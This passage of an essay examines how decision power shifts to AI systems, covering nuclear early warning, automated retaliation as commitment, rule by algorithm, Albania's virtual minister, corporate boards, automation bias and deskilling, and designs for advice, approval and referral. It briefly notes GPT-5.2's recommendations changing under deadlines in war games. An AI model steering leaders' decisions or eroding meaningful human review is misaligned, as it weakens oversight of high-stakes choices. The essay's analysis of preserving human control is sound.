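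So the principle rests on political statements that leave a lot open. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk discussion with two former American officials, treats the understanding with China as only a starting point, because AI could also enter early-warning systems and the advice that leaders receive. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still formally be in control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of automation. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

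A state might even want to give up control of its nuclear weapons, because its rivals may then take its threats more seriously. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal, but a leader who has handed the decision to a machine can't lose his nerve at the last moment. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 sitting British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public, according to a Bulgarian news report, Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*. Participants read that Russia had attacked Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When an automated system controlled the strike, the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to favour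 abandoning Estonia's defence. Many participants didn't change their position.

These are moderate effects in an imaginary crisis, but the motive matters because it is unrelated to competence. The machine is attractive because it can't reconsider. Yet during the Cold War, warning systems falsely reported attacks several times, and people prevented a catastrophe by doubting the reports.

### Rule by algorithm

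In Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zsolt Kapelner imagines a cluster of algorithms that gradually takes over lawmaking, administration and perhaps the courts, and produces much better results than people do. The case for accepting this extends an argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know most. Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, argues that citizens have a right to competent government. On this argument, that right is a reason to let experts rule if they would govern better than voters, and to let algorithms rule if they would govern better than experts.

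One objection is that people would have to supply the algorithms' values. Kapelner answers that politicians get their values from parents and teachers, and we still regard their decisions as their own. Another objection is that political decisions can't be better or worse, only more or less to someone's liking. He replies that Nazi Germany's basic aims were clearly worse than many alternatives.

Estlund's objection to epistocracy is harder to answer. He thinks power over people needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. But a reasonable person could suspect that the experts share some hidden bias, perhaps because most of them come from rich families. John Danaher has a similar worry about algorithms. If citizens can't find out the reasons for an algorithm's decisions, they can reasonably suspect that they would reject those reasons. Both arguments require only that reasonable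 people could disagree about whether the bias exists.

Kapelner isn't persuaded. He thinks rulers owe people this kind of justification because subjecting someone to another person's will treats her as an inferior. The algorithms in his example have no will, so nobody is ruling anybody, just as in a well-functioning democracy. He rejects rule by algorithm instead because it would place unacceptable limits on people's freedom.

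His answer to Estlund depends on his assumption that the algorithms are independent of the people who make them. Any system a government could buy would have owners who can update it, and citizens would have good reason to worry about what those owners want. The appeal to freedom seems stronger. Voters who can throw out a mediocre government keep some control over their own future, which they would lose under an excellent one that they could not remove. How much competence to give up for that control is a value judgement, and people who live under a cruel or corrupt government might be willing to give up very little.

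Albania has tried something like rule by algorithm on a small scale. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister and said that it would take over decisions on public tenders to keep them free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with a person, whatever the software did. Using a program doesn't rule out bribery, because somebody has to choose its criteria and that person can be bribed. A firm that loses a tender needs to know who that person is and where to appeal.

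### What boards can hand over

Companies let machines make huge numbers of small decisions, such as whether to approve a card payment. The law makes it harder for directors to hand over their own jobs. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, but VITAL was not legally a director. However, directors can generally rely on reports from their staff, and a machine could shape almost everything they read.

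Hill describes how this can go wrong even if everyone does their part competently. An analyst writes a careful report, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. At each stage an assumption or a doubt can drop out, a process Hill calls *qualification attrition*. Suppose the analyst wrote that closing the plant has a 60 per cent chance of saving 40 million and a 40 per cent chance of saving only 25 million, because a lease might not end on time. By the time the figures reach the board, the briefing says "40 million". The average is actually 34 million, so a director who values a job at 35,000 should vote to shrink, but the briefing will lead her to vote to close. She has used her own values, and she had full authority, but she was voting on a different decision from the one the analyst described. (Hill offers this as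 a theory and has not yet tested it. Long chains of human assistants lose caveats too.)

Some laws reserve particular decisions for people. California's 2026 ban covers firing decisions made by AI alone. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. These rules may not cover a manager who clicks "approve" on forty dismissals in ten minutes, because a person has taken part in each decision. The European Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about a German credit agency, ruling that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily. That test depends on how people use the output, so a cursory human approval is much less likely to take a decision outside the law.

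These laws concern decisions about individuals, so they may do little about strategic ones. A worker could have a right to a human decision if a machine selects them for dismissal, but 900 workers might not if their board closes a plant on a machine's advice.

### How power moves without anyone handing it over

The 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues showed why a busy person might sensibly leave some decisions to a machine. People also do this without meaning to. Renic quotes a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify people as targets in Gaza. Abraham's sources said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. An officer working at that speed could approve 180 targets in an hour, and would have hardly any basis for refusing one even though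 he had the power to do so.

Experiments suggest that people adopt a machine's mistakes even without such pressure. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported on people who solved reasoning puzzles with an optional AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Solving puzzles is very different from making decisions about war, where advisers argue with one another, but it allowed the researchers to know which advice was wrong.

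Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work, and those who trusted it more reported thinking less critically about its output. As Hill notes, a survey like this can't show that AI caused the difference. People may check less when the task is easy and they expect the AI to get it right, which would be reasonable.

A reviewer's skill can also fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI was the cause, human approval may offer less protection the longer an organisation relies on AI.

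Time pressure can have the same effect on people who know the risks. Suppose two rival states have systems that recommend a response within a minute, and each state requires an hour of human review. Either could gain an advantage by cutting its review to ten minutes, and the other would then have to follow. Both could end up with no real review, although both would prefer that they had kept the full hour. Deadlines can also change what the machine recommends, as GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's war games suggests.

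Officials also have an incentive to defer to the machine. If a decision turns out badly, a minister who followed the machine's advice can say that she relied on the best available system, while one who overruled it takes all the blame. The prospect of an inquiry, which is meant to make ministers careful, may therefore lead them to follow advice they doubt.

An organisation can test whether the people who approve a machine's recommendations would catch a bad one. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into their scans. A ministry could similarly mix a few faulty recommendations in with the real ones, at least in exercises, and count how many its officials catch. Renic calls for similar tests to find the points at which people lose the ability or the inclination to overrule a system.

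### Advice, approval, referral and delegation within set aims

An organisation that wants to keep its people in charge could limit the machine to advice. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose advice whose reasoning people can inspect and change. A language model drafts the arguments for and against an option, and a separate program uses fixed rules to work out which conclusion they support. If a doctor adds that her patient has a condition that makes the recommended drug dangerous, the program recalculates and may recommend against it. People set the goals and values. This method would make it easier to see which assumption a recommendation depends on. It might also take longer than people working alone, and Vasileiou and colleagues say that researchers still need ways to measure whether teams of people and machines make better decisions.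 The advice would also still cover only the options the machine has listed.

Human approval is often less safe than it looks, because people have limited attention. Suppose a board has 40 hours a month to review a machine's recommendations. It can spend four hours on each of ten, or two minutes on each of 1,200. If it reviews all 1,200, its approval will be close to a formality. The board would have more control if it let the machine decide 1,190 of them within strict limits and examined the other ten properly.

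This is the attraction of Chang's proposal that the machine refer hard choices to people. Its weakness is that the machine decides which choices are hard. If it has never learned that the board cares about the river, it won't refer a decision that would pollute the river, and the board won't know there was anything to discuss. A board could guard against this by using two or three of its ten places for decisions picked at random from those the machine didn't refer. Referral also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers, as Johnson's drones show.

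Letting machines decide on their own within aims that people set fits Moor's rule that people should keep control of the basic goals. This suits decisions like driving speeds, which come up constantly and which people can adjust later. Strategic decisions are rarer and harder to undo, and a machine with a long record of good routine decisions has not been tested on them. Delegating a strategic decision would make sense mainly when people have no time to act.

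Much delegation is justified because people don't have enough attention to make every decision themselves. That reason hardly applies to starting a war, since governments face the decision rarely enough to examine it every time and usually have weeks to consider a war of choice. They may lack time in a sudden crisis, but they can sometimes prepare in ways that give them more. For example, a country whose nuclear submarines could survive a surprise attack doesn't have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real, so it has much less need for a machine that can decide that quickly.
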